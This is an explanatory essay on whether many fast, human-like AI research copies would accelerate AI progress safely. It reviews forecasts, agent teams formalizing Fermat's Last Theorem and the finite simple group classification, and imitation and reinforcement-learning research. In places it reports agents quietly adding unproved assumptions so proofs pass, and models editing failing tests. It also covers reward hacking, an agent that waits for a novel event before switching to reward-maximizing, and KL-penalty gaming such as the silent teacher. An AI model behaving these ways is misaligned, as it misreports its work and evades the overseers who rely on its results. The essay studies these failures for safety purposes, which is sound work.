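The argument works only if adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a counterexample: a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much water hardly grows more. To explain why AI research should be different, they imagine aliens who have computers like ours but think 50 times more slowly than people. NormalCorp would look as incredibly fast to these aliens as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect the next increase in speed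 to help as much as the last, unless there is a specific reason to think the returns to faster thinking run out at human speed.

One can test this with Whitfill and Wu's measure of how easily thinking replaces computing power. The table uses a standard economic formula and assumes that thinking and computing power matter equally at NormalCorp. It also assumes that SlowCorp has 1/160 as much effective labor as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 160 times as much. It ignores differences in staff quality.

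| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp is slower than NormalCorp by | AutomatedCorp is faster than NormalCorp by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 2.9 times | 55 times |
| 1 | 13 times | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 80 times | 2 times |
| 0 (close to their second model) | 160 times | no faster |

The two steps are the same size only when the elasticity is 1. Below that, SlowCorp does terribly and AutomatedCorp gains little, so the intuition that SlowCorp would do terribly is weak evidence that AutomatedCorp would progress much faster. Someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck should share that intuition about SlowCorp.

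Greenblatt and Lifland's main reply to the wheat example is that AI companies have increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet started the current boom. Progress continued throughout, so research doesn't seem to need any particular ratio of people to chips. A commenter objected that the bottleneck is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. That number did not grow ten-million-fold, because the largest models grew too. The commenter thought extra chips would plausibly have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment bigger than AlexNet.

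In response, a co-author of the post doubted that researchers learn so little about large models from small experiments, and suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. It might use a thousandth of the training computation, a reduction equivalent to losing a bit over four years of progress in algorithms, and then run many experiments near that scale. The commenter agreed that this was plausible but asked whether researchers could have developed reasoning models through any number of experiments on GPT-2, from 2019, which may have been too weak to show any sign that the methods worked. Another commenter guessed that companies usually prove new training methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale. The co-author answered that the strongest version of this view would make all past progress irrelevant to future AI, yet developers still use old ideas such as the transformer,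 the design behind today's language models.

Chan and colleagues reviewed the question in September 2026 and called the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these extrapolations, but nobody outside the companies has enough data to say how much they can improve. If the largest experiments remain necessary, ordinary fast copies could still do much useful work but would not compress decades of AI progress into a few years.

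Another objection is that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and today's methods are not designed for that ratio. A commenter pointed out that a field that had always had few people and abundant chips would have automated far more of its experiments and learned to train large models in a day. A SlowCorp in that field would do much better than the one in the thought experiment. Nobody knows how much better, so the comparison is a less reliable guide to AutomatedCorp.

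### What five researchers expected

An early set of interviews comes closer to the proposal, because the copies in it are no better than the people they replace. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports these interviews, held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each employee, equally skilled but working 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies.

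| Researcher | Progress without copies, and time needed with them | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

All these numbers are much smaller than a 900-fold increase in labor. Most of the five said the main constraint was the time and computing that experiments take, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments. They disagreed most about how much the copies could do with the same chips. One expected that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would give a 5 percent gain, while another expected a tenfold speed-up. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from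 5 percent to somewhere between 10 and 100 times.

One researcher thought careful planning would add little because competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Others expected large gains from copies that read the entire research literature and shared ideas at once, or from avoiding experiments based on confused questions. A large organization might waste less effort if its members didn't have competing interests.

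Five people are a tiny sample, and they were guessing about a situation none of them had seen, since AI agents did not yet do much research. Forethought found them through existing contacts and thinks they probably expect faster AI progress than most researchers. Even so, only Researcher 3 expected several decades of progress within about three years.

### Ordinary instances and better ones

The forecasts with the most dramatic results generally assume more than ordinary researchers.

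| Forecast | Quality of each instance | Field | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel laureate | Biology and medicine | about 10 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, conservative case | Human level in the baseline, probably better in practice | All technology | over 30 times |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | World's 100 best AI researchers | AI algorithms | about 20 times |
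| Forethought's interviews | Same as current staff | AI capabilities | 1.5 to 20 times |

The instances in Greenblatt and Lifland's forecast are still within the human range, so the forecast could support the first premise if developers can copy the best people instead of average ones. But their figure is only for the initial pace. Even if AutomatedCorp starts out more than 20 times as fast, Greenblatt and Lifland are confident only that it would make at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in its first year, because further improvements get harder to find and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

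Sustained acceleration usually requires the researchers themselves to change. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which yields more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. The loop speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the growing workforce then outruns the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress slows down if r is below 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Training runs might be such a bottleneck, because they can take three months or more, which is over 12 subjective years for a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person.

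A lab that followed the proposal could run only part of this loop. It could use more efficient software to run more copies or run them faster, but it would have to keep each copy at human level while its competitors ran better ones.

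## What teams of AI agents have done so far

Most of the forecasts above were about teams of AI researchers that did not exist yet. In the second half of 2026, teams of AI agents completed two very large mathematics projects within weeks, and several studies measured how well agents do research that is harder to check. In each case, the gain could have come from the agents' speed, their numbers or their individual ability. It also matters whether the agents discovered something new or checked what people already knew.

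### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Two months into the review of an earlier version, a reviewer's question had exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to close. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, including the steps that a human author would skip as obvious. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize a proof of the theorem. The project is funded until September 2029 and aims by then only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

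In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The agents ran on an internal version of Claude, the company's language model, and wrote about six billion tokens to produce 13 million lines of Lean containing 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. Both Lean and a second, independently written checker accepted the finished proof.

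Six billion tokens are about 100 years of work for one person at Epoch AI's rate for human thought, 240,000 tokens per working day. Token counts are a crude measure of useful thinking, but they help to separate the agents' speed from the size of the team. If "dozens" means 50 agents, each wrote about 126 tokens per second on average, roughly 15 times the human rate, and worked around the clock. The team was therefore large and fast, but no single agent came close to 100 times human speed.

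The agents expected the work to take longer than it did. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in two hours and 16 minutes that another agent had estimated would take weeks. The agent that finished it explained that one of its own earlier proofs already contained the hard part. The estimates may reflect how long such steps take people, so they are weak evidence of how much the agents sped up the work.

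Adding agents did not help until they had a good way to divide the work. In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated one another's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University built. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on, so any agent can see what is ready to work on.

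In the finished proof, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Much of this repetition arose because agents on the platform proved each statement separately. Working separately made the proof longer but let many agents work without waiting for each other.

The agents also checked each other's work, and this went better than one might expect from copies of a single model. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Unlike the shared errors on the Fermi questions, many of these errors were probably slips, which a second agent can catch, especially by checking in a different way. A false statement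 that every reviewer missed would have wasted time but could not have entered the proof, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove it.

### A thousand agents in 29 hours

Anthropic later repeated the project with many more agents and a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 finished in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database. No researcher steered them, and they did not have Prove2Me. They wrote a third as many tokens as the first team and produced a proof a seventh as long.

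They also started with help from Anthropic, which gave them 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones leading to it), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so the absence of a human director was less significant than it would have been in August.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first because the larger team wrote tokens about three times as fast as the smaller one and needed only about a third as many, as the table shows.

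| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 50 (assumed) | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens in total | 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,400 |
| Tokens per second, average agent | 126 | 19 |
| Average agent compared with human thought | 15 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast |

The faster writing must come from having more agents, because the average agent wrote much more slowly than before. Many of the helpers were probably waiting for Lean to check something or for the lead to give them work. The lower token use could come from the better model, the head start or a more direct proof, and we can't tell which from the two runs.

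For the same reason, they give only a rough idea of the parallelization exponent. The exponent would be 0.74 if the twentyfold increase in agents caused the whole ninefold speedup, and 0.37 if it caused only the faster writing. Both values are within the range forecasters assume, but they also depend on the guess that the first run used 50 agents.

Martin also describes a hardware limit on the number of agents. When Anthropic put all the agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

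### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, and probably no one has ever checked every connection between the articles.

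*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a complete version in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. The company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines. People did much more here than in the Fermat runs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors, some for mathematics and some for engineering.

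*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that those people first turned the literature into a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents then claimed one by one. Early on, agents often finished a task by quietly adding an assumption that nobody had proved. The article compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy trucks by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid, but they proved something weaker than the project needed. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them.

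On October 13, less than two weeks into the work, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining problems had many smaller ones hidden inside them, and the agents could not tell how close they were to the goal. Progress resumed after the staff split the work into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how each piece would contribute to the final result. The agents were fast and numerous enough that day, but they lacked a good division of the problem.

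Some of the published arguments were wrong, so the project went beyond checking them. Most of the problems were typographical errors or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the published record that it considered noteworthy. The most serious concerned John Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups never leads outside the family, but the agents found a case where it does.

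Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The key idea for another route came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976, and the agents completed that route by stating and proving a new result in group theory. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that did not need the new result. The result is still real mathematics, though minor compared with the theorem it helped to prove, and the agents reached it with help from people who had spent decades on the subject.

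| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Human direction | occasional priorities | none during the run, but a list of milestones | plan, coordination and help with the main obstacles |
| Check | Lean and an independent checker | Lean | Lean |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 2 million | 43.1 million |
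| What was new | the verification | a faster, shorter verification | the verification, corrections and one result |

In all three runs, the agents knew from the start that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it. That removes much of the uncertainty of research, in which people can spend years on an approach that fails. Anthropic draws the same distinction between the Fermat project and AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Still, formalizing these proofs took more than transcription. When one Claude agent got stuck on a step of Mazur's argument, it found a different, algebraic argument.

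Formal proof also suits teams unusually well, because the agents share one goal and each statement is a separate job with a clear test. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied teams without these advantages. They gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Appointing a leader and clearly stating priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. A research collective would presumably have one employer instead of many users, but its members would still compete for the same computer chips.

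### Research that software cannot fully check

Some problems in alignment research have a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small openly available models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

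This is closer to discovery than the formalizations are, since nobody had given the agents a working method to copy. But, as with the parallel laboratories in *AgentRxiv*, comparing only the best results favors whoever makes the most attempts. The score is also a proxy. A method that lowers measured deception might make a model more honest, or only make its deception harder to detect with that measure.

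Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* better isolates individual ability. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts. Extra copies or faster thinking can't explain that advantage, because Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the computing that the experiments used, not the time taken or the number of thinkers. The result therefore gives little support to a proposal that keeps each instance at an ordinary human level.

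In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its employees' work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

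On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. Running more copies would not obviously fix these problems, because every copy would share them. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a team of them could finish a report in minutes and fail to recognize that it needed another draft.

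A difference in the tasks helps explain the contrast with *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks end in a score, so a model can check whether an experiment helped. Much of Epoch AI's work requires a person to judge what matters and whether the argument is good enough.

### Acceleration at one company

A company that uses AI throughout its research does all these kinds of work, so its overall pace might show their combined effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

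A doubling is near the bottom of the range of earlier forecasts, but most of those are for AI systems doing nearly all the work, while METR measured a company that also employs people. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI tends to do best. Epoch AI's results suggest that progress on other tasks could be slower.

METR's estimate is probably the most relevant number available for the first premise. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The published assessment therefore gives little basis for estimating how much of the gain came from more copies, faster work or better models. Even complete data might not settle this, because Anthropic's models were improving throughout the period.

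### What a clean test would hold fixed

None of these cases tests the proposal, which concerns many ordinary, human-like researchers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes its agents as unlike people in many ways. They can work longer and know more than any person, but they make things up and are prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

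The Fermat agents show how much that breadth of knowledge can matter. They recalled details from papers by Wiles, Mazur and Kenneth Ribet and fixed the errors Lean reported, and few human number theorists could do both. Anthropic used external safeguards in the second run rather than relying on the agents' resemblance to people to keep it safe. Martin explains that each agent worked without internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions.

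Strong selection does almost no harm to formal proofs because Lean checks them nearly exactly, and most research has no test that good. An agent can try a thousand versions of a proof and keep the one that Lean accepts. That is ten bits of selection, but the accepted proof is valid however many others failed. Lean is not perfect, though. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug that made Lean accept a bogus, very short proof of the same theorem, which is a good reason to use a second checker, as Anthropic did. Lean also can't check whether a statement is the intended one, which is how Axiom ran into trouble with hidden assumptions.

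A controlled test of speed and the number of copies would use the same model, tools, starting material and computing power for experiments in every run. Researchers could then vary the number of copies in one set of runs and the speed of each copy in another. They could start with the second Fermat run, having the same version of Claude try the same 60 statements with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each on its own virtual machine. The finishing times would give a much better estimate of the parallelization exponent than two runs with different models.

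A test of the whole proposal would be harder to set up. Researchers would need to record what people do at many points in a research project, to measure how often each copy does something a person in the same position would not. They would also need to count the attempts the team discards, to measure how much selection it applies as a whole. The agents should work on an open problem, and experts should judge the answer without giving the agents a score to aim at while they work.

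The second Fermat team wrote roughly two billion tokens, which is about 33 years of work for one person at the human rate. Ten researchers would need more than three years to do as much thinking, so a test comparing agents with people would have to use problems that a few people can finish in weeks.

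## Whether each instance stays human-like

Measuring how often a copy does something that a person in its place would not requires a definition of "human-like." A system can be human-level in its results without being human-like in its behavior, and the argument's second premise needs human-like behavior. A system can also be human-like in its process, if it arrives at its behavior by something like human thinking. That would be a reason to expect human-like behavior in untested situations.

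### Chess programs that play like people

Chess is a good way to test whether a program that performs at a human level also plays like a human, because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games between players of known strength. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a champion chess program, each limited to looking a set number of moves ahead. Chess sites commonly weaken programs this way so that people can beat them. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. If weakening Stockfish made it play like a person, the weaker versions should have been best at predicting weak players' moves. A weakened Stockfish can match a club player's results while making different mistakes.

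McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a neural network called Maia on human chess games. They made a version for each of nine skill ranges, and each version predicted moves best for players near the range it was trained on. Maia plays much more like a human than Stockfish does, but it isn't clear that its process is more human-like, because it picks moves without looking ahead at all, and few human players do that.

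The best programs of this kind still miss many moves. *Otter* (2026) describes a program that predicts the exact human move 55.23 percent of the time, compared with 53.25 percent for Maia's successor, Maia 2. These scores understate how closely the programs match human behavior, because players choose different moves in the same position. If half of all players would capture a pawn and half would retreat, even a perfect imitator would predict a given player's move only half the time. Otter also uses the clock and the earlier moves, and a version given only the position scored 47.61 percent. People's choices depend on their circumstances, and nobody has records of people who think 100 times faster than everyone around them.

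Imitating one person takes more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting Maia to a single player improved its predictions by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method needs about 20 games. A lab copying one scientist would have far fewer than 5,000 complete research projects to learn from.

### Predicting a person and being one

Language models also learn by predicting people, and Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this need not make them think like people. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote it only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the factors would have to factor each product, which is far harder. Likewise, a person makes mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes that person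 will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone's errors perfectly without being prone to them herself.

The argument is about what training rewards, and several commenters thought it proved less than the title suggests. It shows that a predictor can keep improving after it reaches human ability, but not whether a real model, with limited size and training, becomes an actress or something more like the person it plays. The actress is still a useful warning for the proposal. Her behavior is human-like while she plays the part, but an audience can't tell from the performance what she would do afterward.

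### Exact imitation

In his 2018 critique of Christiano's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky called imitation its most interesting idea, because an exact imitation of a person would have that person's values. Ordinary training offers no such assurance. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit cellphone signals. If the AI writes exactly what a trustworthy programmer would have written, the program contains nothing the programmer would not have put there.

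However, Yudkowsky thinks exact imitation demands more ability than outperforming the person. Building a Go program that beats Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but nobody can imitate one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs the abilities of what it imitates as well as its own. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any human, and its developers would have a dangerous superintelligence before they had a safe researcher.

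If a lab settles for an inexact imitation, it matters how the imitation is inexact. If the developers knew that the AI behaved exactly like Christiano except for being five IQ points duller, Yudkowsky would still expect it not to hide anything in its programs. If they knew only that people couldn't tell it from a human, he would expect no protection, because the AI could do anything that people fail to notice.

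Large numbers of copies make undetected differences more serious. Suppose that once in every 10,000 actions, an imitation does something no person would do. An inspector who checks 1,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A million copies that each take 1,000 actions a day would do it about 100,000 times a day.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the problem, but he did not think it was plausible and did not rely on it. He planned to use two other safeguards. In informed oversight, a smarter AI with access to the weaker one's internal workings checks whether an action has harmful side effects. Reliability means finding the situations where the AI is likely to behave badly, or showing that there are none. He expected his imitations to make many mistakes, and wanted them to fail incompetently rather than dangerously. He considered both safeguards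 hard to build, and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

This reply may save Christiano's plan, but it abandons the reasoning behind the second premise. If safety comes from oversight, a lab has less reason to keep its copies human-like, and the case for the plan depends on how good the overseer is.

Yudkowsky's argument is also weaker against the proposal than against exact imitation. The proposal only requires that a copy do dangerous things no more often than a researcher would, and a copy could meet that requirement while missing thousands of harmless details of the researcher's behavior. But it is hard to know whether the details it misses are harmless.

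### From imitation to reward

Today's research agents start as imitators of human text, but further training makes them less so. A model that has only learned to predict human text is called a base model, and it is the closest thing to a human-like source that labs have. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with answers that a computer can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker gives a point to each one whose final answer is right. Training then makes the choices in the higher-scoring answers more likely and those in the others less likely. Because the score depends only on the final answer, this can reinforce ways of reasoning that no person has used.

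Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that this training changes models less than many people had assumed. They measured how many problems models could solve at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after the training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

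The trained models solved almost no problems that their base models could not. A base model also assigned high probability to their solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success, since it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's reasoning solved problems that its base model never solved.

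Later studies mostly support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more consistently. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5 percent still counted as newly solvable after Yang reran the models and read the answers.

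### Possible is not the same as likely

The safety argument depends on how often a model does something, not just on whether it could. So the trained model might not be human-like even if, as these results suggest, training only brings out what the imitative model could already do. Suppose a base model finds a certain kind of solution once in 256 attempts, and the trained model finds it nearly every time. Training has added no new ability, but it has made that solution about 256 times as likely, which amounts to about eight bits of selection.

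Programmers sometimes edit a failing test to make it pass, so a model that imitates programmers will occasionally do it too. If the checker can't distinguish an edited test from a real fix, training can make this rare behavior common.

How far training moves a model also depends on the measure. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 percent of the parameters in one family of models changed during this later training. The outputs change much less. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities were nearly the same at more than 83 percent of positions with one training method and more than 98 percent with another. Where they differed, training had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Training a model to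 copy example answers changed the probabilities at many more positions.

Changing a few tokens can still redirect the rest of an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer competition problems, but substituted the trained model's choice of next token at the roughly 4 percent of positions where it differed from the base model's. This recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent.

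| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems solved per attempt | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Average length of an answer | 3,248 tokens | 6,504 tokens |
| Uses of "Wait" per answer | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Different openings among 16 answers | 15.6 | 3.2 |

The base model started its answers in almost as many ways as 16 different people might, while the trained model nearly always used one of three or four openings. A million people would not all choose from the same few openings, even if each one is something a person might write.

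### Whether training can reach new behavior

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out abilities a model already has when the task requires searching for information step by step. They gave models questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. This is weak evidence, because six coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 22 percent of the time. Even on these tasks, the researchers found that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already had.

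Longer training may go further. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers reported that prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems the base model had failed in a great many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests this happens because training perfects simple skills and can then combine them into long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

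One reason ordinary training stays close to the base model is that a problem the model never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. A sequence of gradually harder problems can get around this, because each success makes the next one reachable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys the debate and concludes that the result depends on how close the base model already is to being able to do the task.

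The existing measurements probably understate how far trained models are from human-like. They come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, and the companies' own research agents have probably had much more training on longer tasks. Yang's comparisons also started from models that had already learned to reason at length, many by copying a stronger AI, so a model can stay close to that starting point and still be far from human-like.

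### Why a penalty for straying may fail

The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to the imitator it started as is usually based on KL divergence. This is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that the model's actions give an observer that they came from the trained model rather than the imitator. Cohen and colleagues show why a model that is close to the imitator may not be close to the human.

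Suppose a careful researcher never deletes the records of an experiment. An imitator trained on too few examples to rule out deletion gives it a probability of 1 percent. By the usual measure, the imitator predicts the researcher almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.015 bits. Suppose an agent is then trained on a reward that happens to favor deletion, with a penalty for diverging from the imitator. If the agent deletes the records every time, the penalty reflects a divergence of only 6.6 bits, even though the agent's divergence from the researcher is infinite.

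An imitator that only imitates would delete the records one time in a hundred, which is already bad. The danger is greater when optimizing for a reward favors actions the imitator failed to rule out, as strong quantilization would in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized imitator that treats every possible computer program as a theory of how the human behaves, and gives more weight to shorter programs. One theory is that the human will go on acting normally. Another is that the human will act normally until some event that has never happened before, and will then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both fit the past equally well, however much data there is, so the second gets less weight only because its program is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

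An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximizing its reward, for a total penalty of about 20 bits no matter how long it continues afterward. More training data barely helps, because there is always some fairly simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. Research is supposed to lead to situations that nobody has been in before, and running at 100 times human speed is already such a situation.

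Nobody can build the idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation to about 14 bits in some runs and 29 in others. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and silence left room for many more replies. Starting the silence used up much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used almost none.

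An allowance of 14 bits lets an agent make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely as it was. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student's remarks, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. Another language model compared the conversations and rated Mixtral's original teacher above the 29-bit agent 89 percent of the time.

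The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, inhuman behavior while staying only a small distance from it. It doesn't show that real models would do something catastrophic that way, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. But it does suggest that developers should limit the total distance rather than the distance per token. Even a limit of a thousandth of a bit per token adds up to 100 bits over 100,000 tokens, several times what the silent teachers had, and a copy that works for years would write far more tokens than that. Some newer training methods, including DAPO, which both Yue and colleagues and the Qwen team studied, have no penalty on distance.

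Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible theories about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the researcher would never delete the records under one theory, deletion gets a probability of zero. The leftover probability is the chance that the imitator stops and asks a human what to do. As long as the true theory is in the set, an agent that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the human.

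No one knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, though Cohen and colleagues prove that its requests for help would become rare over time. Even rare requests would significantly delay a fast copy, because at 100 times human speed, an hour's wait for an answer lasts more than four subjective days. The requests would also come most often in the newest areas of research.

### A thousand subjective years

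Even a perfect imitation of a person might not stay human-like. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. No human has lived that long, so nobody knows what a person would do by the end.

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future economy run by emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. Hanson expects these minds to age even if their hardware doesn't wear out. Like people, they would become more skilled at what they know and less able to learn anything new as they gain experience. Employers would eventually replace them with younger copies. On this view, a researcher who thought for a thousand years might become rigid before becoming dangerous, so the plan would still fail.

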